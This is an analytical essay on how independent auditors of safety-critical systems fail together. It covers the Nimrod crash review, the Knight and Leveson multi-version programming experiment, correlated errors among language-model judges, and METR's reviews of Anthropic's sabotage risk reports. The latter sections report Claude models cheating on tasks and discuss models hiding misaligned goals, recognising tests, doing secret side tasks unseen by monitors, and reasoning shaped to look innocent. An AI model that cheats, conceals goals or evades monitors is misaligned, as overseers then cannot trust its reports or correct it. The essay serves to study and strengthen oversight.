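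It is hard to know how much QinetiQ's signature reduced the project team's own checking. The team was overstretched and had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, so it might not have read the reports carefully anyway. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* draws attention to Haddon-Cave's remark that the Ministry had "outsourced its thinking", which it began to do when it hired BAE. Still, QinetiQ was well placed to interrupt this. If it had replied that it had not read the reports and could not sign, the project team would have found it much harder to accept them that year. The team would also have had to notice that it had no proper auditor, which was easy to overlook when a company called the "independent adviser" was at the meetings.

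### Responses and criticism

When the Review came out, the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised again for the mistakes (Ministry of Defence, *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review*, 2009). QinetiQ wanted time to study the report and promised to learn from it (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). BAE responded, "The cause of the accident will never finally be determined."

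BAE had a point about the fuel. Investigators had photographs and some recording equipment, but enemy activity cut short their work at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. Haddon-Cave could give only probabilities for where the fuel came from. He considered an overflow during refuelling most likely, a leaking coupling next, and damage from a failed duct much less likely, but he had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel. Whatever the source of the fuel, BAE's statement does not explain why the company left 40% of the hazards open or let its customer think the work was finished.

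Haddon-Cave was a second auditor, since an RAF Board of Inquiry had already investigated the accident. He accepted its findings as a sound basis for his work after two outside agencies, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch and the US Air Force Safety Center, had confirmed its main conclusions. He also looked for new evidence and found some that made an overflow the most probable source of the fuel. He rejected parts of the coroner's conclusions and explained why. A reader can learn much more from this than from a statement that he agreed with the Board.

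A campaigning website disputes the Review's account of who was to blame. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* argues that Haddon-Cave disregarded evidence of systemic failures going back to the mid-1980s and dated them from 1998 instead. It claims that he therefore blamed officers who had inherited the problems and praised some of their predecessors. It also says the people he named had no right of reply. Baber did give the Review an interview, which its chapter on cuts quotes, but that may not have given him a chance to answer specific criticisms.

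If the website is right about the dates, the Review was unfair to some senior officers, and the Ministry's problems were older and deeper than the Review reported. That would not make QinetiQ's conduct look any better, because an adviser to an organisation with a long history of weak safety management has more reason to read the reports.

### What the Ministry changed

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and bring them in-house. Each type of aircraft would have one concise document, supported by a single risk register, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role in writing it. He also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would concentrate on managing risks instead of assuming safety. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that the risks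 are under control and state where more work is needed. A Nimrod safety case written that way would have had to put H73 near the front.

Length also makes checking harder. *DesCert* warns that no evaluator would have the resources to find every flaw in an argument that covered every source of failure in full detail. It adds that the Nimrod safety case distracted from the simple requirement that fuel and ignition should not meet outside the engines' combustion chambers. A second auditor could have started with that requirement and asked BAE where on the aircraft the two might meet.

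Haddon-Cave made independence one of his four principles for military airworthiness. He called for an independent regulator and recommended changes to the relationships between the Ministry, BAE and QinetiQ. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations in December 2009, 62 in full and 18 in principle, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). The government rejected the name "Risk Cases" and a proposal for a professional body for safety experts. The Military Aviation Authority, the new regulator, began work on 1 April 2010.

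Haddon-Cave had proposed that the regulator own the risk cases, which might have made it responsible for documents it also had to judge. The regulator's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, makes the operator responsible for identifying and managing the risks, on the grounds that the operator understands the system. This should leave the regulator freer to criticise the safety case.

The Ministry soon examined another BAE safety case, for the Nimrod MRA4, the aircraft due to replace XV230's type. While validating it in September 2010, Ministry staff found a potentially serious design defect, a hot air pipe close to an uninsulated fuel line, according to a press report copied in the forum thread *Nimrod MRA.4*.

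## The Knight and Leveson experiment: separate checkers that fail together

QinetiQ endorsed work that it had not read. A second auditor that repeats all the tests can add far more evidence, but the earlier figure for such an auditor assumed that its errors were independent of the testing firm's. In the 1980s, two computer scientists tested a similar assumption about programmers and found that it was wrong.

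### Twenty-seven programs

Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes use N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and they fail independently, two or more will fail on about three inputs in a million. The Airbus A310 used two separate programs to control its slats and flaps. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red if two programs disagreed.

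In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile, and it produced 241 yes-or-no results for each input. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another and emailed their questions about the specification.

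Each program then had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. They counted a failure on an input if any of the 241 results differed or the program crashed.

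The programs were very good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. To find out whether this could be chance, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate P, the probability that two or more would fail on the same input if failures were independent. With n inputs and K joint failures, the test statistic is

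z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

This statistic measures how many standard deviations the result lies from what independence predicts. A value above 2.33 would reject independence at the 99% confidence level, and the experiment's value was 100.51. That implies about 126 joint failures would be expected under independence, a tenth of the number observed. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

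Some pairs failed together much more often than others. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would probably never have failed on the same input. But the Irvine program failed on all 323 of the inputs that defeated the Virginia one, so someone using it to check the Virginia program would not have had a correct answer for any of those inputs.

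This pair was extreme. The paper's counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about one time in 54. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in 1,900. A second program was therefore a much weaker check than an independent one would have been, though it was still right most of the time when the first was wrong.

### Why the programmers made the same mistakes

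Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to work out whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only one of these cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

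The specification does not seem to have caused these mistakes, since researchers had already used an earlier version in another experiment and corrected its ambiguities. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem were harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Another possibility is that compilers and ordinary testing catch most mistakes that only one programmer makes, so the ones that remain tend to be common misunderstandings.

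Two programs can also fail on the same input because of different faults. An unusual input can be difficult in several ways, and each program may handle it badly for a different reason. Some of the faults that caused joint failures in the experiment were in seemingly unrelated parts of the programs, which puzzled Knight and Leveson at first. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later studied the faults in detail in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

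Similarly, two AI auditors might both miss a model's hacking ability on long tasks, one because it stops the model too early and the other because its software loses track of what the model has done. If they compared their methods, they would find no mistake in common.

### The critics and the authors' reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students disputed the experiment. Avizienis wrote that the results reflected the quality of "their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". The critics also objected that the programs were small and that 200 tests were too few. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

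Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that nobody had tested whether the UCLA programs failed independently. Counting identical faults could not settle that question, because different faults can cause joint failures. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which gave the programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson also defended the quality of their own programs, which failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement for the experiment, and the students had already tested the programs themselves.

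The reply is persuasive on these points. The use of students and small programs is a fairer criticism, but it applies to the UCLA experiments too. Professionals also might not make more varied mistakes, since they may have learned the same habits. The most experienced real-time programmer in the Knight and Leveson experiment wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others' programs.

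The best answer to the critics is a larger NASA-led study, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991) published as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. It tested 20 programs from four universities on about 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, it also found that failures were not independent, and one of their critics, John Kelly, was on the team.

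Using several versions still made a large difference in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote among three failed on about 40. Given the individual failure rates, a vote among three independent programs would have failed on only about one. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work by Les Hatton that similarly concluded that several versions can make a system usefully more reliable even if they don't fail independently.

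The difference between 40 failures and one matters most when a failure could kill people. American regulators expect critical systems in airliners to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, because measuring how often two programs fail together would take an impractical amount of testing.

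### Some cases are harder for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain mathematically why programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. For each input, let θ be the share of all programmers whose programs would get it wrong. If two programmers are chosen at random, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

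P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and is zero only if every input is equally hard. So when some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent. A particular pair may still fail together less often, since two programs might happen to fail on entirely different inputs.

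The same reasoning applies to auditors looking for flaws. Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If p is the share each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses (0 if the misses are independent, 1 if both always miss the same flaws), then

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.4, the probability that both auditors miss a flaw is 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 4.6%. The insurer who assumed independence would expect both auditors to miss 10 in every 1,000 flaws, but they would miss 46.

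Differences in difficulty alone can produce this correlation. In a hypothetical set of 1,100 flaws, 1,000 are easy to find and 100 are hard. Each auditor misses 4% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, which is 40 + 70 = 110 flaws, or 10% of the total. Within each group, the auditors' misses are independent. Both auditors then miss about 2 of the easy flaws and 49 of the hard ones, or 4.6% of the total. With a third auditor of the same kind, all three would miss 3.1%, whereas independence across the whole set would predict 0.1%.

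Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which a system needs a failure rate below one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but 17 are needed once some inputs are harder than others. Extra versions can also make a majority vote worse. If 60% of programmers get a certain input wrong, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority. An insurer that sides with the majority of auditors could have the same problem with a type of flaw that most auditors don't know how to find.

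It therefore helps to choose a second auditor that finds different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, and showed that using different methods makes joint failures less likely. If the testing firm has tested a model on 50 intrusion tasks, the institute might learn more by having skilled hackers work alongside the model for a week than by writing 50 more tasks.

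### Independence from whom, and in what?

IEEE 1012 is the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers' standard for checking that software meets its requirements and does what its users need. The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) sorts software into four levels by how serious and how likely the consequences of an error are. At the top two levels, the verifiers must write and run their own tests. At the lower levels, they can use the developer's results for most tests, and some kinds of test are not required. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) also varies its requirements by level.

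The usual definition, given in *Definition of IV&V*, a Malaysian government page, requires independent verifiers to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Technically independent verifiers did not help to build the software, and they form their own understanding of the problem and use their own methods and tools. Managerially independent verifiers decide what to examine and can report what they find without the developer's permission. Financially independent verifiers have a budget that the developer does not control.

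Technical independence directly reduces common error. An auditor with its own scoring script will not repeat a bug in the developer's script. The other two kinds mainly reduce bias, because they make it harder for the developer to steer the auditor away from a problem, suppress a finding or threaten to cut off funding. They can help with common error indirectly, since an auditor needs time, money and freedom to design different tests.

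An AI auditor could easily have one kind of independence without the others. An institute paid by a charity to examine a model would be free of the financial pressure, but it might still use the developer's test software and repeat its mistakes. A contractor who depends on the developer for most of its income might write excellent new tests and then describe the results too favorably.

Even technical independence only reduces common errors. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately, chose their own algorithms and had no reason to protect one another's programs, but they still misunderstood the same geometry.

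### Language models that make the same mistakes

Auditors now use language models to read transcripts, score answers and write tests. METR, for instance, used an OpenAI model to help analyse an incident involving OpenAI's own agents. A model can read thousands of pages that no human team has time for, but two auditors may then depend on the same model, or on models with similar weaknesses.

The low cost of model-written code has also revived interest in N-version programming, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that existing research mostly measures whether such programs work and how different they look. Two programs can look very different and still fail on the same inputs.

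*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared mistakes, compared 71 models' answers on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. In another set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

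These percentages may overstate the problem somewhat. If the answer key is wrong, two good models can both give the right answer and be counted as making the same mistake. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, so people would not choose among them at random either. But tempting wrong answers are still a danger for an auditor, because a second model may give the same ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared the mistakes of 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accurate models agreeing more often because they are right. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. The researchers also had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar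 to their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%.

Kim and colleagues explain how this can happen. A judge model that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it. They found that judges gave too-high scores to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. An auditor should therefore be wary of using a developer's model to grade another of that developer's models.

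Two studies from 2026 estimate how many independent judges a panel of models is worth. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39 among nine models, so the panel was worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when independence would have predicted fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models judged 1,133 pairs of answers. Their errors had a correlation of 0.21, which made them worth 3.51 independent judges. Using models from different families, or giving them differently worded instructions, did not eliminate the shared errors.

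By this formula, adding judges soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.39, even a million models would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

### When two auditors use the same model

Suppose the testing firm and the institute both use a language model to search transcripts for signs of dangerous behaviour, and each misses 10% of them. The table shows how many signs they would both miss. The two middle rows use the correlations from the 2026 studies, which tested other tasks, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen in an audit.

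| How the auditors' misses are related | Signs that both miss | Share of the first auditor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% | 90% |
| Correlation of 0.21, as among the ten judges | 2.9% | 71% |
| Correlation of 0.39, as among the nine judges | 4.5% | 55% |
| Identical | 10.0% | 0% |

If both auditors give the same model the same transcripts and similar instructions, they will probably be close to the last row. The institute would then add little, as with the earlier re-performer that was fooled by the same bad data as the firm. This case is worse because running new tests might not help. If the shared model fails to detect a certain kind of dangerous behaviour, it would miss that behaviour in the new transcripts too.

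A different model would probably be better, but the institute should not assume that a model from another company makes independent errors. It could check by giving both models transcripts that experts have labelled and counting how often both models miss the same ones. Both auditors should also say which models they used and for what, since an insurer can't otherwise tell that the two reports share a weakness.

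People could also read a random sample of the transcripts that the model did not flag. If 3% of the unflagged transcripts contain dangerous behaviour, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though the readers still have to recognise the behaviour.

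## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Two auditors who use the same language model may miss the same problem. An outside reviewer of an AI developer's self-assessment can be even less independent, because the developer supplies the tests, the data and most of the explanations.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports, which argue with evidence that a model's risk is at a stated level. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, has reviewed two of these reports and one section of a third. Anthropic is the first auditor here, assessing itself, and METR is the second.

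METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews. It also published what it had seen, what it could not check and where it disagreed, so readers can estimate how much its agreement is worth as evidence.

### What METR received in 2025

Anthropic's pilot report assessed whether Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 might sabotage work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding weaknesses in code, poisoning the training data of future models or copying themselves off the company's computers. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

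The official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR the unredacted draft report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the other material Anthropic shared: a draft review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind a ruling that Opus 4 had not reached a certain level of autonomy. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

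METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, which listed assumptions METR expected to rely on in its judgement. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. (METR had used a similar list when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.) One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. Others were that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on tests, that training had not punished it for writing down thoughts about deception, and that Anthropic had not withheld anything researchers would consider essential. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers, so readers cannot see which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

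To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic called for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

The plan was good for the same reason that an auditor should write to the bank instead of accepting a letter from the client. But one interview could not achieve much. If one relevant employee in ten knew something that contradicted the official answers, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10% chance of reaching such a person, and ten would have a 65% chance.

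METR also asked for more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic had checked its monitoring software, whether any employee had raised concerns as a whistleblower, and how much more "effective compute" had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Effective compute is an estimate of the computation needed to reach a given performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR wanted the comparison as evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. Anthropic explained how it had produced the estimates, but METR could not directly verify them.

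METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own collection of model behaviour, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the behaviours in the collection did not closely match those the monitors were meant to detect. That may have been the right decision, but it meant that METR did not repeat any of Anthropic's tests. An accountant who relies on a company's internal auditors has to repeat some of their work.

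### Training pressure that was not negligible

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Monitors can read this text, known as the chain of thought, and may catch a model planning something it shouldn't. The text becomes less useful if training rewards the model for how its reasoning looks, because the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway.

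In its answers to the checklist, Anthropic first indicated that the training pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the risk report.

A reader of the published report could not have done this, because the mistake was in Anthropic's understanding of its own training process. Correcting it required someone inside the company to look again. METR contributed by identifying the fact as important and continuing to ask about it.

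The correction also affected METR's opinion. One of METR's most serious remaining objections was that a model might learn to pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it, especially if training had put pressure on the model's reasoning. The developer's first answer would have made that objection look weaker than it was.

The episode is good evidence that METR's questions could uncover mistakes, but METR did not find this one itself. METR relied on Anthropic to investigate competently and report an inconvenient result, which Anthropic did. METR would have found it much harder to catch a developer that repeated its first answer.

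### The verdict and the redactions

METR sorted its objections by severity. Minor issues were very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. Significant issues created real uncertainty about one of the claims but did not, in METR's view, affect the main conclusion. Critical issues probably would affect it. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic had addressed many of the earlier issues by then, but some in the final version were new, so the drop is not an exact count of corrections. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) confirms that the company edited its draft in response to the reviews.

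The three remaining significant issues all concerned how Anthropic could know its claims were true. METR thought Opus 4 might have bad intentions that it did not write down, or might recognise when it was being tested and behave better than usual. It also wanted to know how Anthropic had decided that some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning training data, were too complex for the model. Overall, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

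Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it had removed from the published report. The passages were fairly short and covered how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how the models differed from each other, and how its internal research was going. METR thought the stated reasons for the removals, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets, were justified on balance. It also confirmed that the public version marked every place where text was missing. METR's comments are useful evidence because readers could not otherwise know whether the cuts hid a serious problem.

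The only group of redactions METR considered material to its assessment covered the differences between models, including the compute estimates. Anthropic added a summary of this information to the public report at METR's suggestion. But METR had been unable to verify the estimates, so readers have its assurance that the redaction was reasonable but not that the estimates were accurate.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic also had the right to review METR's text before publication. METR understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to let Anthropic approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic made no changes to the text.

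### Agreement without certainty about Opus 4.6

The second review, in early 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. METR received the draft report on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft of its review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report, and METR wrote a second version of its review to match. When it published both versions of the review, METR (2026) recommended the one about the original report, which shows readers what was wrong with the report before Anthropic revised it.

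METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points. Some answers resolved or reduced its concerns. For instance, Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training tasks for any that might encourage a model to seek power. METR at first considered the information about these scans seriously inadequate. Anthropic then shared more results and disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those. METR reduced the issue from significant to minor, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Revisions to the report removed another two significant issues and six minor ones.

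METR again agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. But it marked itself "Uncertain" on one of the report's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. ("Misaligned" here means contrary to what the developer intended.) METR gave the same verdict on that claim in its updated review, published under the same title.

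This uncertainty also affects another claim. Anthropic reported that its tests had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and METR agreed. But a model that hid such goals could produce the same result. If METR doubts whether the tests would have revealed them, its agreement should not reassure a reader much.

METR had two specific reasons for doubt. It thought models could probably recognise many of Anthropic's invented scenarios as artificial, and it knew of bad behaviour that the tests had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could handle, METR had found Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 attempts and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in five. The two sets of tests used different software and cheating-detection methods, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of its attempts.

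These tests gave METR its own evidence, although it had not run the time measurements specifically for the review. They cover cheating and general ability more directly than hidden goals, but Anthropic's report did not include their results.

METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic demonstrations of new abilities. This clean record was reasonable evidence against an obviously dangerous model, but much weaker evidence against one that could hide its intentions and wait, which is the possibility METR was uncertain about. As with the Nimrod's 30 years of flying, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely a clean record would be if the danger were real. An insurer who has already taken the record into account from news about Opus 4.6 should avoid counting it again through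 METR's conclusion, which partly relies on it.

### One flawed experiment

Anthropic privately told METR about flaws in one of its experiments, SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing while it does ordinary work. Anthropic's published results suggested that Opus 4.6 was much better at this than earlier models, but because of the flaws, they probably overstated its ability.

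This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act secretly, but also slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in the report's other experiments.

An example shows why both reactions make sense. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that 2% or 20% of a developer's experiments are flawed, so she expects 11% to be flawed. She then picks one experiment at random and finds a flaw. This is ten times as likely if the rate is 20%, so the odds in favor of that rate become 10 to 1, and she now expects about 18% of the remaining experiments to be flawed.

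The adjustment should be smaller in Anthropic's case, because METR did not pick the experiment at random. Anthropic disclosed the flaw itself, and a company that looks hard for its own mistakes will find more of them than one that doesn't. METR's slight increase seems about right. Its review also gave the public information about the flaw that the risk report had not contained.

Because the review process was still a pilot, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's whole review, which is more power than it needed to protect its secrets. A developer with a veto could allow favourable reviews and block the others, leaving readers with a misleading sample. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so people could have noticed if no review appeared. METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the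 model, but stated that the missing details did not matter much to its conclusions. METR wants future agreements to limit the developer to redactions.

### A survey of sixteen employees

The third review covered the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. If AI could do most of the work of AI researchers, progress might become dangerously fast. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

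METR thought this was poor evidence. When employees estimated the probability that the model could become such a replacement within three months, the lowest option was "under 50%". If all 16 had believed the chance was 40%, the survey would still have recorded them as thinking it unlikely. The survey's title also mentioned the official risk level that Anthropic was trying to rule out, and a key table contained questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Both could have influenced the answers.

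Five employees had initially chosen a higher probability. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. This may have been a reasonable way to correct misunderstandings, but it would have missed any employee who misread the question and wrongly answered "under 50%".

In fact, one of the five never directly answered that the chance was below 50%. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's earlier review of Opus 4.6 had criticised the same survey but still stated that all five employees changed their answers to negative ones. METR had evidently accepted Anthropic's account on that point and found the error only when it examined the survey more closely. Even then, it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

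METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate. From that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated much research.

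METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the argument for it, a distinction that a headline such as "METR agrees with Anthropic" would hide. METR's agreement can be more valuable because it reached the conclusion partly through its own tests, but that agreement should not increase anyone's confidence in the survey.

### The error that exposed written reasoning

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed a mistake in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. The mistake occurred during reinforcement learning, in which software called reward code scores each of a model's attempts at a task, known as episodes, and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scores well. Anthropic generally meant to keep the model's written reasoning hidden from the reward code, but a technical error gave the code access to it in about 8% of episodes.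 All of these episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, or a small set of science and maths tasks.

The same error had affected Opus 4.6, which METR had reviewed a few weeks earlier, and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gave the 8% figure for Mythos Preview but did not state the share for the other two models.

METR could not have found the error just by reading the risk report, but it might have found it by asking Anthropic. The 2025 checklist included the assumption that the model had received no negative reward for expressing bad intentions in its reasoning, and a question of this kind had led Anthropic to correct itself. METR's account of the Opus 4.6 review doesn't mention a checklist, although METR may have raised the subject in one of its two dozen questions.

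Asking Anthropic whether the reward code saw the reasoning would have revealed the error only if Anthropic had then checked. If its staff did not yet know about the error, they could have honestly answered no, and more interviews would not have helped. METR had come close to the right part of the system when it asked about the scan of training tasks, but that scan was looking for incentives to seek power, not for software that passed the wrong text to the reward code.

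A reviewer with access to the training records would have had a much better chance. Suppose the reviewer picks 100 episodes at random and traces what the reward code received in each. If 8% are affected, the probability that the sample includes at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

Even a reviewer who recognised the problem in only half of the affected episodes would have about a 98% chance of finding it. She would have to examine the input to the reward code, though, because the model's reasoning and answer might look normal.

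Random sampling is much less likely to catch rare errors. A separate, smaller exposure of Opus 4.6's reasoning affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a random sample of 100 episodes would have had less than a 1% chance of including an affected one.

The problem continued in later models. Anthropic's August 2026 report estimated that written reasoning had leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a summary on the investment platform Webull. The company aims to reduce this share to below 0.1%.

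| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% (Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at least) | 93.5% | 110 |
| 0.1% (upper limit of Anthropic's target) | 9.5% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller Opus 4.6 error) | 1.0% | About 30,000 |

If Anthropic meets its target, a reviewer will need a better method than reading random episodes. She could take stored episodes from every type of training task, change only the written reasoning, and run the reward code again. If the score changed by more than its usual variation, the code must have had access to the reasoning. A computer could run this test thousands of times. Testing each type of task separately would help because errors like this one tend to be concentrated in a few types.

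### Whether the error undermines METR's conclusion

The best defence of the Opus 4.6 report is that its conclusion relied little on the model's written reasoning being honest. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had little confidence that any leading model would describe its reasoning completely and accurately. Anthropic relied more on the narrower claim that a model probably can't do complicated step-by-step reasoning without writing the steps down. In one experiment, researchers replaced the model's written reasoning on maths problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved the problems just as well. This suggests it was not using the original wording as a secret code.

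If that claim is right, accidentally rewarding a model for innocent-looking reasoning might make it less likely to write down a bad intention without making it much better at carrying out a complicated plan in secret. In many of the affected episodes, the reward code may also have ignored the reasoning and checked only the result, such as whether a spreadsheet contained the right total.

But some episodes used a preference model, an AI system that scores how good a response is, which could easily have rewarded reasoning that looked better. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason invisibly or keep secrets.

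The defence is probably enough to preserve the conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe. It is weaker for the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals. Anthropic was reassured partly because it knew of no case in which the model seemed to be actively hiding its actions from a monitor that could read its reasoning. If training had rewarded cleaner-looking reasoning, the lack of visible attempts would be weaker evidence. METR now seems to have been right to mark itself uncertain about the hidden-goals claim before Anthropic disclosed the error.

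The error, like the flawed SHADE-Arena experiment, should also lower a reader's confidence in Anthropic's account of its own training. In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic found out late that training had put more pressure on its models' reasoning than it had thought.

### Who reviewed the later reports

METR's three reviews do not cover Mythos Preview or anything after it. Anthropic gave its internal Stress-Testing Team access to the unredacted report on Mythos Preview and promised to show it to some external reviewers, who would also comment on the redactions.

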